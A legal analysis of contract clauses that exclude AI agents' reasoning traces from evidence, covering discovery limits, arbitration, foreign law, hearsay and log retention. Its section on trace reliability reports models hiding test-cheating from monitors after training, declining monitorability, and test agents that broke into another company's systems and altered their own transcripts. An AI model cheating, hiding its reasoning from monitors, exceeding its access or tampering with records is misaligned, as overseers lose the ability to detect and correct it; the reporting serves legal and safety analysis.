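In a 2002 article that Noyes discusses, David Taylor and Sara Cliffe complain that courts have turned agreements about procedure into a "super contract". A party can normally break a contract and pay for the loss, but courts hold litigants to these agreements almost automatically. Taylor and Cliffe also distinguish between waiving a right during a lawsuit and agreeing beforehand to waive it. A lawyer who fails to object at trial has heard the question and can guess the answer, while a company that signs part (d) does not know what the dispute will be about or whether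 the other side's agent will leave a trace. Noyes finds it odd that courts would enforce a waiver made mid-trial for nothing in return, but not one that a company agreed to in exchange for a better price.

Agreeing on limits before a dispute can also make the bargain fairer because, as Erickson points out, the parties do not yet know which of them the limits will hurt. Once the buyer in the sensor case has read its own agent's damaging trace, it will insist on excluding traces and the supplier will refuse. In August, before either knew of a problem, they could have agreed on a rule based on cost alone.

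This works only if both parties are equally ignorant. Thornburg's *Designer Trials* (2006) describes how a company that signs the same contract thousands of times can plan for the lawsuits it expects. Her model clause, between an imaginary Acme Corporation and a consumer or employee, limits each side to ten written questions and three hours to present its case, and rules out juries and appeals. These limits apply equally to both parties, but each one helps Acme because the individual has the burden of proof and Acme has the files.

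Part (d) could work the same way. A supplier whose agent closes thousands of sales a month can learn from its own logs how the agent uses the word "quarter". A customer with a single order could learn this only through discovery, so the supplier loses less even though both formally give up the same right. This would be less of a concern if both sides had lawyers, since the customer's lawyer could ask for a definition of "quarter" or a lower price in return.

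Courts do not always require the parties to have equal bargaining power. Thornburg recounts *In re Prudential*, a 2004 Texas case about a restaurant lease. The tenants, a married couple who had not gone to school beyond eighth grade, had waived a jury in paragraph 53 of 67 and said they had not read it. The Texas Supreme Court enforced the waiver because they had negotiated leases before, had gone over this one with a lawyer and had obtained changes to it. The court also reasoned that if people can give up a trial altogether by choosing arbitration, they can give up a jury. Part (d) goes further than a jury waiver, which changes who finds the facts but not what evidence they may see.

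### A clause that almost nobody writes

Precedent is scarce because companies almost never limit discovery by contract. Under the conventional theory of contracts, which Blair summarises in *Procedural Autonomy*, parties replace the law's default terms whenever doing so makes the deal more valuable. Companies complain constantly about the cost of discovery, so the theory predicts that they would limit it often.

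Much of the evidence comes from Hoffman, who wrote the sample clause. For *Whither Bespoke Procedure?* (2014), he searched a database of more than 7.5 million exhibits that public companies had filed with the US securities regulator, many of them contracts, for terms such as "discovery", "interrogatory" and "deposition". He found only one agreement that limited the scope of discovery in a future court case, a standard contract for Mazda dealers, and even that only narrowed the issues the parties could litigate. He also read 1,281 credit card contracts from 370 issuers and found no limits on discovery in court. Hoffman treats the results as a rough guide to which terms are common, because keyword searches miss unusual wording and companies file only their more important contracts. Still, jury waivers were far more common, appearing in more than a thousand contracts a year in the same database.

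Erickson did no survey of her own but gathered the counts from this and other studies. They show that limits are only a little more common when the parties choose arbitration:

| Contracts studied | Share that addressed discovery |
|---|---|
| Credit card agreements with arbitration clauses | 2.1% |
| Chief executives' employment agreements | 6% |
| Franchise agreements (a sample of 28) | about 21% |

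There is just as little case law. Hoffman found one published decision that upheld an advance limit on discovery, *Elliott-McGowan v. Republic Productions* (1956). The contract let one company inspect the other's books only within a year of each statement of account, and a federal trial judge in New York enforced that limit. A leading treatise criticised the decision, arguing that such terms usually reflect unequal bargaining power and frustrate the public interest in uncovering the facts. In the following decades only three decisions cited the case, none of them on this point.

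Terms about admissibility are slightly more common, but they mostly let evidence in. Hoffman counted 52 contracts that waived objections to copies of documents and another 83 that declared documents authentic without further proof. The clauses most similar to part (d) keep statements made in mediation out of a later trial. A search for them returned 48 results, and they largely repeat a rule that courts already apply to settlement talks. Companies seldom try to create an exclusion that the law does not already favour, which fits the distinction in *Mezzanatto*.

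The explanation Erickson finds most convincing for the rarity of discovery limits is that contract terms tend to stay the same until a shock, such as a court ruling or a new technology, makes the whole market reconsider them. Discovery has become expensive too gradually to provide that shock. Lawyers also have reasons not to be the first to propose limits. Their firms earn money from discovery, and a client that later cannot get a crucial document can blame the lawyer who proposed the limit. Erickson finds other explanations less convincing. Parties may be unable to predict which documents they will need, but they regularly accept uncertainty about prices and wages. They may rely on arbitration to control costs, but discovery in arbitration has been growing. The terms may be hard to draft, but a cap on the number of depositions is simple.

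AI agents could be the missing shock. ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication, already describes preserving and producing agent traces as a practical problem for litigation teams in 2026. Traces could also widen the gap between what parties produce and what they use at trial. In a 2008 survey of large companies that Erickson cites, parties to expensive lawsuits produced 1,044 pages for every page that became a trial exhibit. Yet drafters have been slow to react. Bloomberg Law's *AI's Risks Fly Under Contract Drafters' Radar* (2026) reports that AI-specific terms are rare among more than 670 publicly filed technology agreements signed since the start of 2023. Lawyers will also still fear being blamed for recommending part (d) if a client later needs its opponent's trace.

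Erickson thinks courts would probably enforce ordinary discovery limits between sophisticated companies, because a judge can reason properly from whatever facts the parties provide. She is more careful than Noyes about the legal authority for this. Rule 29, the federal rule that lets parties change discovery procedures, applies "unless the court orders otherwise". It also uses the word "stipulate", which lawyers normally use for agreements made once a case has begun, so it is unclear whether the rule covers a promise that two companies made months before anyone sued.

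### More room in arbitration

An arbitrator is a private decision-maker whom the parties appoint by contract, so the objection that private parties are rewriting a public institution's rules mostly doesn't apply. Arbitrators usually apply no formal rules of evidence, and many arbitration bodies allow only limited discovery by default. Erickson quotes the McCammon Group's rules, which allow no discovery unless the parties agree to it or the law requires it. The International Bar Association's rules require a party to identify the documents it wants, or a narrow category of them, and explain why they are material to the outcome. A promise not to demand traces would look quite normal in arbitration.

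The main limit is Section 10 of the Federal Arbitration Act, which lets a court vacate (cancel) an award if the arbitrators were guilty of misconduct in "refusing to hear evidence pertinent and material to the controversy". Federal appeals courts have refused to let parties contract out of this review entirely. A company that lost because the arbitrator excluded a trace could therefore ask a judge to vacate the award.

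A challenge to the award would probably fail. Courts read the provision narrowly and ask whether the hearing was fundamentally unfair. An arbitrator who applies a rule that both companies wrote is hard to accuse of misconduct, and part (d) gives the arbitrator a reason to treat the trace as immaterial to the contract's meaning. The award is most at risk when the excluded evidence is the only proof of a point. In *Tempo Shain v. Bertek* (1997), a federal appeals court vacated an award because the arbitrators had refused to wait for a former executive whose wife was seriously ill, although he was the only witness to parts of the negotiation. An agent's trace could similarly be the only evidence of what one side understood, but the parties in *Tempo Shain* had not agreed beforehand to exclude the witness's testimony.

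Arbitrators know that excluding evidence is riskier for an award than admitting it, so many admit doubtful material and give it whatever weight it deserves. The fallback in part (f) fits this practice. An arbitrator could admit the supplier's trace, note that the parties wanted it to have no weight, and decide from the signed order and the messages. The award would be safer than if the arbitrator had excluded the trace.

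### France and England

Article 1356 of the French Civil Code allows contracts about proof when they concern rights that the parties are free to give up, which covers most commercial claims. The rule grew partly out of disputes about machines. In the *Crédicas* decision of 1989, France's highest civil court accepted that a lender and its customers could agree to treat the use of a card and secret code as proof of a transaction.

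The article also bars parties from contradicting the law's own irrebuttable presumptions, which are conclusions that no evidence can overturn, and from creating one in favour of either party. The promises not to demand or offer traces should survive, at least as promises between the companies, though a French judge can order an investigation without being asked. The conclusive order is more vulnerable. The companies could say that it binds both equally, but if the supplier's system alone generates the order, the buyer can argue that the supplier has made its own record impossible to challenge, and a French court would probably let the buyer try to disprove it.

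English courts have long enforced clauses that make one party's certificate conclusive, particularly in banking. In *Bache v. Banque Vernes* (1973), the Court of Appeal made a bank pay on a guarantee after a commodity broker gave notice that a customer had defaulted, even though the customer disputed the debt. Any mistake could be corrected after the bank had paid.

The UK Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Sara & Hossein Asset Holdings v. Blacks Outdoor Retail* (2023). Blacks leased shop premises in Liverpool and had to pay a share of the landlord's costs. The lease made the landlord's certificate of the amount due conclusive unless it contained a "manifest or mathematical error or fraud". When the landlord certified more than £400,000 over two years, Blacks objected that some of the work was unnecessary, and the landlord argued that its certificate was final. The majority held that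 Blacks had to pay the certified sum at once but could sue to recover any part it did not owe. Otherwise, the majority reasoned, the landlord would have been the judge in its own cause. Lord Briggs dissented because he found no basis for this compromise in the lease's wording.

Judges are thus willing to enforce a clause that makes a document conclusive, but they decide which questions the document settles. Under part (d), the order is conclusive evidence of "the terms agreed". A judge could accept that the parties agreed to delivery "by the end of the quarter" and still have to decide which quarter they meant. Because both companies sign the order, it is easier to defend as conclusive than a landlord's certificate.

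The Blacks lease also had an exception for obvious errors, which the sample clause lacks. Suppose the agents settled on $40 a sensor in their messages, but a software fault put $44 in the signed order, adding $40,000 to the price. The messages are not on part (d)'s list of excluded material, but the word "conclusive" seems to bar any evidence that contradicts the order. Courts can normally correct a document that misstates what both sides agreed, a remedy that American lawyers call reformation. Exception (e)(ii) allows agents' logs to show whether the order is the "genuine and complete record" of the transaction, but this might not help the buyer, because an order with a wrong price can be both genuine and complete. A judge would probably correct the price anyway, but an exception for errors in recording the agreed terms would make it clear that the court can do so.

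The ban on offering traces would change little in England, because judges there already refuse to interpret a contract by looking at earlier negotiations or at what one side privately intended. The House of Lords reaffirmed the rule on negotiations in *Chartbrook v. Persimmon* (2009). However, under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, restricting the rules of evidence can count as restricting liability, so a company that puts part (d) in its standard terms may have to show that the clause is reasonable.

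### Consumers

Under the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, a term that a business did not individually negotiate with a consumer is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance against the consumer. An annex lists terms that may be unfair, including those "unduly restricting the evidence available" to the consumer. A listed term is not automatically unfair, so a court would still consider how much it disadvantaged the consumer.

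In the sample purchase of $199 sneakers with "Standard Shipping", a buyer in the EU might receive the shoes after a month. If the shop's sales agent had instructions to treat standard shipping as five days, those instructions would be the buyer's best evidence, and part (d) would exclude them. The shop could respond that the buyer still has the order and the chat. The buyer may not need the instructions, because the directive also requires courts to resolve doubts about a written term in the consumer's favour. That reduces the harm from part (d) but leaves the shop little reason to include it.

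American consumers have less certain protection. Courts have refused to enforce severe discovery limits they found unconscionable, or extremely unfair, especially where the stronger party wrote the contract. But Erickson notes that the Supreme Court's 2011 decision in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* casts doubt on using unconscionability to challenge limited discovery in arbitration. Arbitration bodies' rules may then matter more. JAMS, a large American provider, requires consumer arbitration clauses to allow the exchange of relevant, non-privileged information.

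### How each promise would probably fare

These predictions rest on analogy. The two columns for companies assume American law, lawyers on both sides and no allegation of fraud.

| Promise | Two companies in court | Two companies in arbitration | A consumer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not to demand the material | Probably enforceable, but the judge can still order production, and either side can demand the logs for another purpose | Enforceable in most cases | Doubtful in the US; at serious risk in the EU if the business holds the only good evidence |
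| Not to offer the material | Uncertain: likely to hold if other evidence can settle the meaning, and weakest if a trace would change the result | Probably enforceable, though a cautious arbitrator may admit the material and discount it | Weaker than between companies, especially if the business wrote the term and the consumer had no real choice |
| To treat the signed order as conclusive | Enforceable for the wording, but not for what ambiguous words mean; probably open to correction if the order misrecords the deal | Much the same, with less chance of correction on appeal | Strong evidence of the terms, but a court would probably let the consumer prove an error |
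| To give the material no weight | Not binding on the judge, but a good reason to disregard a trace of doubtful value | More persuasive, because the arbitrator's authority comes from the contract | Little effect, since courts tend to read unclear standard terms in the consumer's favour |

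## How far can a reasoning record be trusted?

The case for part (d) rests largely on doubt that traces show why an agent accepted a term. If they don't, a judge loses little by never reading them. Hoffman supports this argument with an experiment published in 2025 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The experiment is good evidence that traces are incomplete, but an incomplete record can still be useful in a lawsuit.

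### Hints that models used but did not mention

For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Anthropic's researchers gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without hints about the answers. One kind of hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option, and another put the answer in the question's metadata. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers inferred that it had used the hint, after allowing for changes that would have happened by chance. They then checked whether the reasoning trace acknowledged the hint.

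Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. Both rates were lower on harder questions. Traces that omitted the hint were also longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a lawyer should not assume that a detailed trace is candid.

These figures cover only questions on which a hint changed the answer, and they measure whether the trace mentioned the hint. They do not mean that three-quarters of what Claude wrote was false. A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down, but a long calculation is harder to do without notes. The hint was also always in the prompt, so a provenance record would have revealed the influence that most of the traces left out.

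People misreport their reasons too. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a test in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly preferred the pair on the far right, yet none gave its position as the reason. Courts still allow people to testify about their reasons, and rely on cross-examination and other evidence to expose mistakes.

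### What newer models leave unwritten

Both models in the Anthropic experiment are now old. Much of the recent research measures monitorability. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines this as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Monitorability is a less demanding standard than faithfulness, because a trace with gaps may still reveal misconduct. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading a model's trace can be far more effective at detecting misbehaviour than looking only at its actions and outputs.

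That advantage is shrinking. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling what their traces contained, which it considered good news for monitoring. But in November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., 2026) concluded that traces will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent. The study measured how well models solve problems without written reasoning and how well they can control the content of their traces, though the researchers called both measures imperfect. Models that were better at predicting text before any further training were also better at reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts, could increase control over the trace, as could training on text written by other models.

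AISI reached a similar conclusion in December. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 gives some of the institute's figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the hardest problems earlier models could solve this way would take about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models do this in ordinary use.

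Choosing between two delivery dates is much easier than solving a 40-minute mathematics problem, so an agent built on a recent model could choose a date without writing anything about the choice. If the reasoning record does not mention the choice, a court should not infer that the agent never considered it.

A litigant may find less evidence against its opponent in the reasoning records of newer models. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a forum post, quotes OpenAI's documentation as showing that Astra's reasoning traces contain less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' traces did. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports the same trend at Anthropic, where Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Lindsey's team is developing tools that examine a model's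 internal activity directly, partly because investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what the model was "thinking". Lindsey writes that concern about the decline of written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy such tools.

### How training can make a trace less informative

Developers can make reasoning traces less trustworthy by penalising models for what they write in them. In March 2025 Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, which describes a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks by satisfying the tests without doing the work. It often wrote down its plan to cheat. The researchers then penalised the model whenever a second model, acting as a monitor, found such a plan in its trace. A little of this training improved the model's behaviour. With more of it, the model still cheated at a significant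 rate but stopped revealing its plans in the trace, so the monitor could no longer detect much of the cheating.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, warned a few months later that the ability to monitor traces may be fragile, and urged developers to consider how their decisions affect it. Developers have since applied this kind of pressure by accident. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes training runs at OpenAI in which grading models had access to the traces of the models they scored. The same happened at Anthropic. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not damaged monitorability, and the Redwood reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis. Small amounts of pressure on traces may therefore do little harm, but nobody has tested whether fear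 of lawsuits would lead companies to apply more.

Training can also make reasoning traces easier to monitor. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe rewarding a model for traces that carry information about its eventual output. They tried this on three models whose traces had become less monitorable, one of them through training against a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. Researchers use these models to study the problem, so the result shows that lost monitorability can be repaired, but it doesn't show that this has been done for commercial agents.

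### Traces, summaries and later explanations

The experiments above concern the text a model writes while it works, but a deployer may never see that text. By mid-2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic normally gave customers of their main reasoning models a summary of it, while DeepSeek returned the text itself. Terms differ between products and change often, so a lawyer would need to check what a particular deployer could obtain on the date of the deal. A company that runs an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) can store all of the model's output on its own servers.

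| Record | Can the deployer usually obtain it? | What it may show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace written during the deal | Yes, if it runs an open-weight model itself; often not from a large provider | Information the agent had and options it wrote about | May omit whatever decided the matter |
| Provider's summary of the trace | Usually, if it saves the summary at the time | The general course of the trace | May also drop a detail that was in the trace |
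| Explanation produced months later | Usually, while the provider still offers the model | How the model now interprets the file | New text, which may change with the wording of the question |

A summary has the same gaps as the trace and may add others. If a party offers a summary to prove exactly what the trace contained, an American court may ask for the original, though it can accept other evidence if the original is lost or cannot be obtained.

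The later explanation is the least reliable of these records, since the model writes it anew from the stored file. Hoffman cites research suggesting that models have a real but limited ability to report on their internal states, and that this ability depends on context. The explanation may still help a lawyer find the relevant page in a long log, but the evidence is the page itself.

Any of these records is less trustworthy if the agent could edit it. In July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes the investigation by Redwood and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The investigators relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts, and METR found that the agents had altered roughly 7% of those it evaluated. The changes were small, but METR could not rule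 out having missed better forgeries. The investigators also could not question the main model afterwards, because OpenAI told them it was no longer available. A commercial purchasing agent is unlikely to behave like this, but the case shows why a deployer should store the record somewhere the agent cannot write to.

### A wrong reason and a useful fact

Suppose the order for the 10,000 sensors describes them as "suitable for the buyer's plant". The sensors fail in the heat, and the buyer claims it never received information about a temperature limit. The supplier obtains the trace of the buyer's agent, which contains "Data sheet revision 7 gives a limit of 60°C. I am choosing this supplier because its price is the lowest." The buyer's expert reruns the agent a hundred times with different prices and finds that it nearly always picks whichever supplier is listed first. The trace is therefore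 wrong about why the agent chose this supplier.

The reasoning record is still good evidence that the agent had the data sheet. A model might guess a limit of 60°C but would be unlikely to guess the revision number as well. If neither detail was in the prompt or the messages, the agent almost certainly got them from the sheet. The log of its tool calls may confirm that it opened the file.

If the trace had not mentioned the data sheet, that would not prove the buyer's agent never saw one, because the models in Anthropic's experiment regularly used information they did not mention. A damaging sentence also needs to be read in context, since a model may write down a possibility and reject it two lines later.

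Part (d) would exclude this trace if the supplier used it to argue about what "suitable" meant. The doubt about the agent's reasons does not justify excluding it, because the supplier would be using it only to show what the agent had read.

### Is a trace hearsay?

The buyer's lawyer might object that the trace is hearsay. The hearsay rule generally excludes a statement made outside court if a party offers it to prove that it is true, partly because the other side cannot cross-examine the speaker. But the federal rules define a statement as a person's assertion. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court therefore held that a map marker and coordinates that Google Earth had generated automatically were not hearsay.

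Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, similarly writes that the hearsay rule is "likely to be inapplicable" to AI output, because cross-examination is the remedy for hearsay and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. This makes AI output easier to admit as evidence, but it doesn't make the output more reliable.

A trace reads more like a person's statement than a map marker does, so a court might hesitate to treat them alike. Even if the court called the trace a statement, the buyer would probably not benefit. A party's own words are admissible against it, as are its agents' words on matters within their role, and the supplier could argue that the trace is one or the other. The buyer would find it harder to use its own agent's trace to prove the buyer's honesty. In the data sheet example, the supplier has an even simpler argument, because it is using the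 words to show what the agent had received, whether or not the sheet was accurate.

Relevance is an obstacle as well as hearsay. Furman notes that a statement offered to prove someone's state of mind is relevant only if that person heard it. By the same logic, a warning in a trace that no employee opened is poor evidence of what the employees knew. The supplier's case would again depend on whether the agent's knowledge counts as the company's, which is unsettled.

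### Proposed Rule 707

Furman, a federal judge, chairs the committee that drafts changes to the federal rules of evidence. The committee has considered for three years whether those rules deal adequately with AI. Rule 702 requires an expert's opinion to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods. The committee was concerned that a party could avoid this test by offering an AI system's conclusion without calling an expert, so it drafted Rule 707 to apply the same requirements to such conclusions.

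The proposal is further from adoption than when it was published for comment. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* traces its history. The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the draft, with the Justice Department dissenting, and the comment period ran from August 2025 to February 2026. Critics thought the rule would cover routine material such as location data, or would require experts whom poorer litigants could not afford. In June 2026 the committee's parent body sent the draft back for more work. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes a symposium planned for October on whether the rule is needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* has since reported that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026)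 had estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years.

The rule would cover only some agent records, because it applies to AI output that would count as expert testimony if a human witness gave it. A purchasing manager who explains why she accepted a price is an ordinary witness, so an agent's trace from the time of the deal might fall outside the rule. An explanation that a model produces months later by analysing the logs looks more like an expert's opinion. Under the revised draft, a party offering that explanation would ordinarily need an expert to show that the system had produced it reliably. Given the evidence on faithfulness, few experts could do so with much confidence.

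For now, judges have to use the existing rules. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, told the committee that current law already allows parties to present AI evidence without a human expert. Many contract disputes will reach state courts, which have their own rules but often follow the federal ones.

### Alternatives to exclusion

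A judge who doubts a trace can give it less weight. In the data sheet example, the judge could believe that the agent had read revision 7 but disbelieve its explanation about price. The judge could also be more sceptical of passages that favour the deployer that produced the trace, especially as models get better at controlling what they write. A fluent account of an agent's reasons may still persuade people, particularly jurors, more than it should. Federal Rule 403 partly addresses this by letting a judge exclude evidence if the risk of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value.

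Expert testimony can help a court understand what a trace leaves out. An expert could apply Anthropic's method to the disputed deal, using the same kind of rerun a buyer might use to prove reliance on a false message. If the provider has retired or updated the model, the test may be impossible or may examine a different agent. The test is also expensive. Fees for two experts could easily use up much of the $60,000 at stake in the late-delivery dispute, and a large supplier can afford them more easily than a small customer can.

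A court could instead require independent evidence to corroborate the trace. American criminal law has long treated confessions this way, and they generally cannot support a conviction without corroboration. The approach suits claims about what an agent read or received, since a tool log or message can often confirm them. It works less well for claims about why the agent acted, because there may be no other record of its reasons, and rerunning the agent shows only how it tends to behave.

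All three approaches require somebody to obtain the traces and argue about them. A contractual exclusion avoids that expense, and two companies might sensibly prefer it even if they expect to lose some useful evidence. But this argument about cost would apply equally to a perfectly faithful trace. Unreliability on its own justifies a narrower rule, under which a court would not accept an agent's later explanation as proof of why it agreed to a term but could still read a trace from the time of the deal to find out what information the agent had.

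## Whom does the clause not bind, and what must be kept anyway?

Two companies can reasonably give up evidence to save money, since they bear the loss if a judge misreads their contract. But other people who never agreed to the clause may need the same evidence. A contract binds only its parties, and Hoffman's sample clause is consistent with that rule. Part (d) makes the signed order conclusive only "as between the parties", and each company waives only its own rights.

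### Regulators, prosecutors and other people's lawsuits

The US Supreme Court applied this principle to a public agency in *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002). A grill operator had agreed to arbitrate any dispute with Waffle House. After the company fired him, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal discrimination law, sued in court and sought compensation for him. The justices allowed the lawsuit because the agency had not signed the arbitration agreement.

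A competition authority that suspected sales agents of fixing the price of sensors could also use its statutory powers to demand the supplier's traces. The supplier could not refuse the authority, or a prosecutor with a grand jury subpoena, because of a contract with one of its customers. A rival that sued the supplier could also subpoena the buyer, even though the buyer was not a party to the lawsuit. The buyer could object that the search would cost too much or expose trade secrets, but its promise to the supplier would not be a valid objection.

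Part (d) doesn't prevent voluntary disclosure either, because a company that answers a regulator's questions is not using traces to argue about the contract's terms. A separate confidentiality term might still prevent it. Exception (e)(v) refers to a "subpoena, or order that a court or tribunal declines to limit", which a cautious lawyer might read as requiring the company to ask a court to limit every subpoena before obeying it. The drafter could remove the doubt by stating that nothing in the clause restricts disclosure to public authorities.

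If the regulator then published a trace, the buyer still could not use it to argue about what "quarter" meant, because part (d) applies to the material wherever it comes from. The judge would ignore the trace at the companies' request, even though the public could read it.

The clause only partly limits an insurer. If the buyer is insured against late deliveries, the policy will usually require the buyer to cooperate when the insurer investigates a claim, so the insurer can ask for the buyer's own traces regardless of the supply contract. After paying the $60,000, the insurer can usually sue the supplier in the buyer's place, a right called subrogation. But it takes over the buyer's rights along with the limits the buyer accepted, so the supplier could invoke part (d) against it.

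### The expert report that Firestone paid to hide

Courts react badly when two companies agree to keep evidence from an outsider. The best-known California example is the state Supreme Court's decision in *Williamson v. Superior Court* (1978). George Williamson, a Shell employee, was injured while fitting a Firestone tire with a machine made by Big Four. He sued all three companies. Big Four's expert, O. Edward Kurt, blamed the tire and not the machine, and Big Four named him as a trial witness.

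Just before Williamson's lawyers were due to question Kurt, Big Four showed his report to Firestone's lawyer. The two companies then agreed that Big Four would withdraw Kurt as a witness, withhold his report and refuse to let Williamson's side question him. In return, Firestone would cover any liability Big Four had for the injuries.

California law normally protects a report that a lawyer commissions for a lawsuit, but the other side can obtain it once the expert becomes a trial witness. Big Four argued that withdrawing Kurt had restored the protection. The court ordered Big Four, by four votes to two, to hand over the report. The majority accepted that a party may withdraw an expert for tactical reasons, but Big Four had withdrawn Kurt because Firestone paid it. Agreements to suppress evidence are void as against public policy, and the majority feared that a different ruling would let parties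 begin "auctioning off a witness' testimony to the highest bidder".

The dissenting judges doubted that this was suppression, since a party may legally keep an expert's report private until it decides to call the expert. Even if the deal was illegal, they saw no reason why Big Four should lose a protection it would otherwise have had. Williamson had hired his own experts, who could apparently examine the same physical evidence. That last point would be harder to make about a reasoning trace, because an outsider's expert cannot recreate a particular trace by inspecting the goods.

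*Williamson* is weak authority against part (d) in a dispute between the two companies that signed it. Williamson complained that other people had traded away evidence he needed, whereas each company restricts only itself, and both agree before they know what the traces contain. A party attacking the clause would still cite the treatise quoted in the opinion, which calls a bargain to conceal or suppress evidence "of course illegal".

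The case matters more for clauses that go further than Hoffman's. If two companies promised each other never to give traces to an injured customer, a California court would probably treat the promise as void and order disclosure. A mutual promise to delete all traces after thirty days is harder to classify. Either company could adopt that schedule on its own to save money or protect privacy, just as Big Four could have withdrawn Kurt on its own. But if the companies promise each other to follow it, an injured person can argue that they bargained to destroy evidence. Two separate deletion policies would therefore carry less legal risk than one shared term.

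### When must a company stop deleting?

In American federal courts, the main rule on lost electronic records is Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The e-Discovery Team's *Rule 37(e)* reproduces its text with the rule-making committee's explanation from 2015. A judge works through these steps:

1. The judge decides whether the company should have preserved the information. The duty begins when litigation is reasonably foreseeable, and depends on how far the company was on notice that a lawsuit was likely and that the information would be relevant. The rule does not apply to anything lost before then.
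2. If the duty had begun, the judge asks whether the company lost the information because it failed to take reasonable steps. The rule does not demand perfection. The judge considers the company's resources and its experience of litigation, and whether the loss came from the routine, good-faith operation of its systems. A company that expects a lawsuit may have to interrupt that routine, which lawyers call a litigation hold.
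3. The judge then asks whether other sources can restore or replace the information. If they can, the matter ends there.
4. If the loss has harmed the other side, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice". For example, the judge might exclude a piece of evidence that the lost record could have contradicted, or let the parties tell the jury about the loss.
5. The harshest measures require a finding that the company intended to deprive the other side of the information. The judge may then presume that the information was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must do so, or decide the whole case against the company.

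Intent is required because a person who destroys a document to keep it out of court probably expects it to hurt their case. Carelessness doesn't support that inference, because the lost record might have helped either side. Some federal courts had allowed juries to presume that a record lost through negligence was unfavorable to the party that lost it, and the committee rejected that approach.

The effect on agent traces depends heavily on dates. Suppose the agents agreed on the sensor order on 20 August, and the buyer first complained on 1 October, the day after it thought delivery was due. If the supplier deletes traces after thirty days, it deleted its agent's trace on 19 September. Nobody at the supplier expected a lawsuit then, so the buyer has no remedy under Rule 37(e).

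If the supplier deletes after sixty days, the trace still exists on 1 October and the supplier should suspend deletion. If its staff forget, and the trace is deleted on 19 October, the judge can order a remedy in proportion to the harm. If a manager reads the trace, dislikes it and lets the scheduled deletion go ahead, the judge can presume that the trace would have hurt the supplier's case.

The dispute is more awkward if the buyer's agent had guessed the supplier's meaning in August. The supplier could argue that a dispute was foreseeable to the buyer from then on. To accept this, a court would have to attribute the agent's foresight to the buyer, and the law on that is unsettled. The supplier would also need evidence from the trace, which the buyer has deleted.

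A company that never stores traces is in an even safer position, because the rule covers the loss of stored information and creates no duty to make a record. A deployer whose model provider returns only a summary may not control the full trace, and the committee gives lack of control as an example of why information can be lost despite reasonable steps. The deployer would still have to preserve any summary it had saved.

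The exclusion clause does not cancel the duty to preserve traces. According to *Amended Rule 37(e)*, an article in *Judicature*, a litigant owes this duty to the courts, not to the other party. But the clause could reduce the consequences of a breach. If the buyer complained about a deleted trace, the supplier could answer that the loss did no harm, because part (d) would have kept the trace out of the argument about "quarter". That answer would fail if the buyer also had a plausible claim for fraud or a dispute about authority, because the clause allows traces to be used in both.

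State courts have their own rules on lost evidence.

### The EU's rules on logs

The European Union's AI Act will require some companies to keep records whether or not they expect a dispute, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that select job applicants. Providers, which develop these systems or sell them under their own name, must ensure that the systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it after it goes on sale.

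Two other articles set the retention period. Article 19 (2024 wording, from artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers to keep automatically generated logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26, as given on the European Commission's website, places a matching duty on deployers. Both duties cover only logs that the provider or deployer controls, and other EU or national law, especially on personal data, can change the period. Banks and other regulated financial institutions must keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

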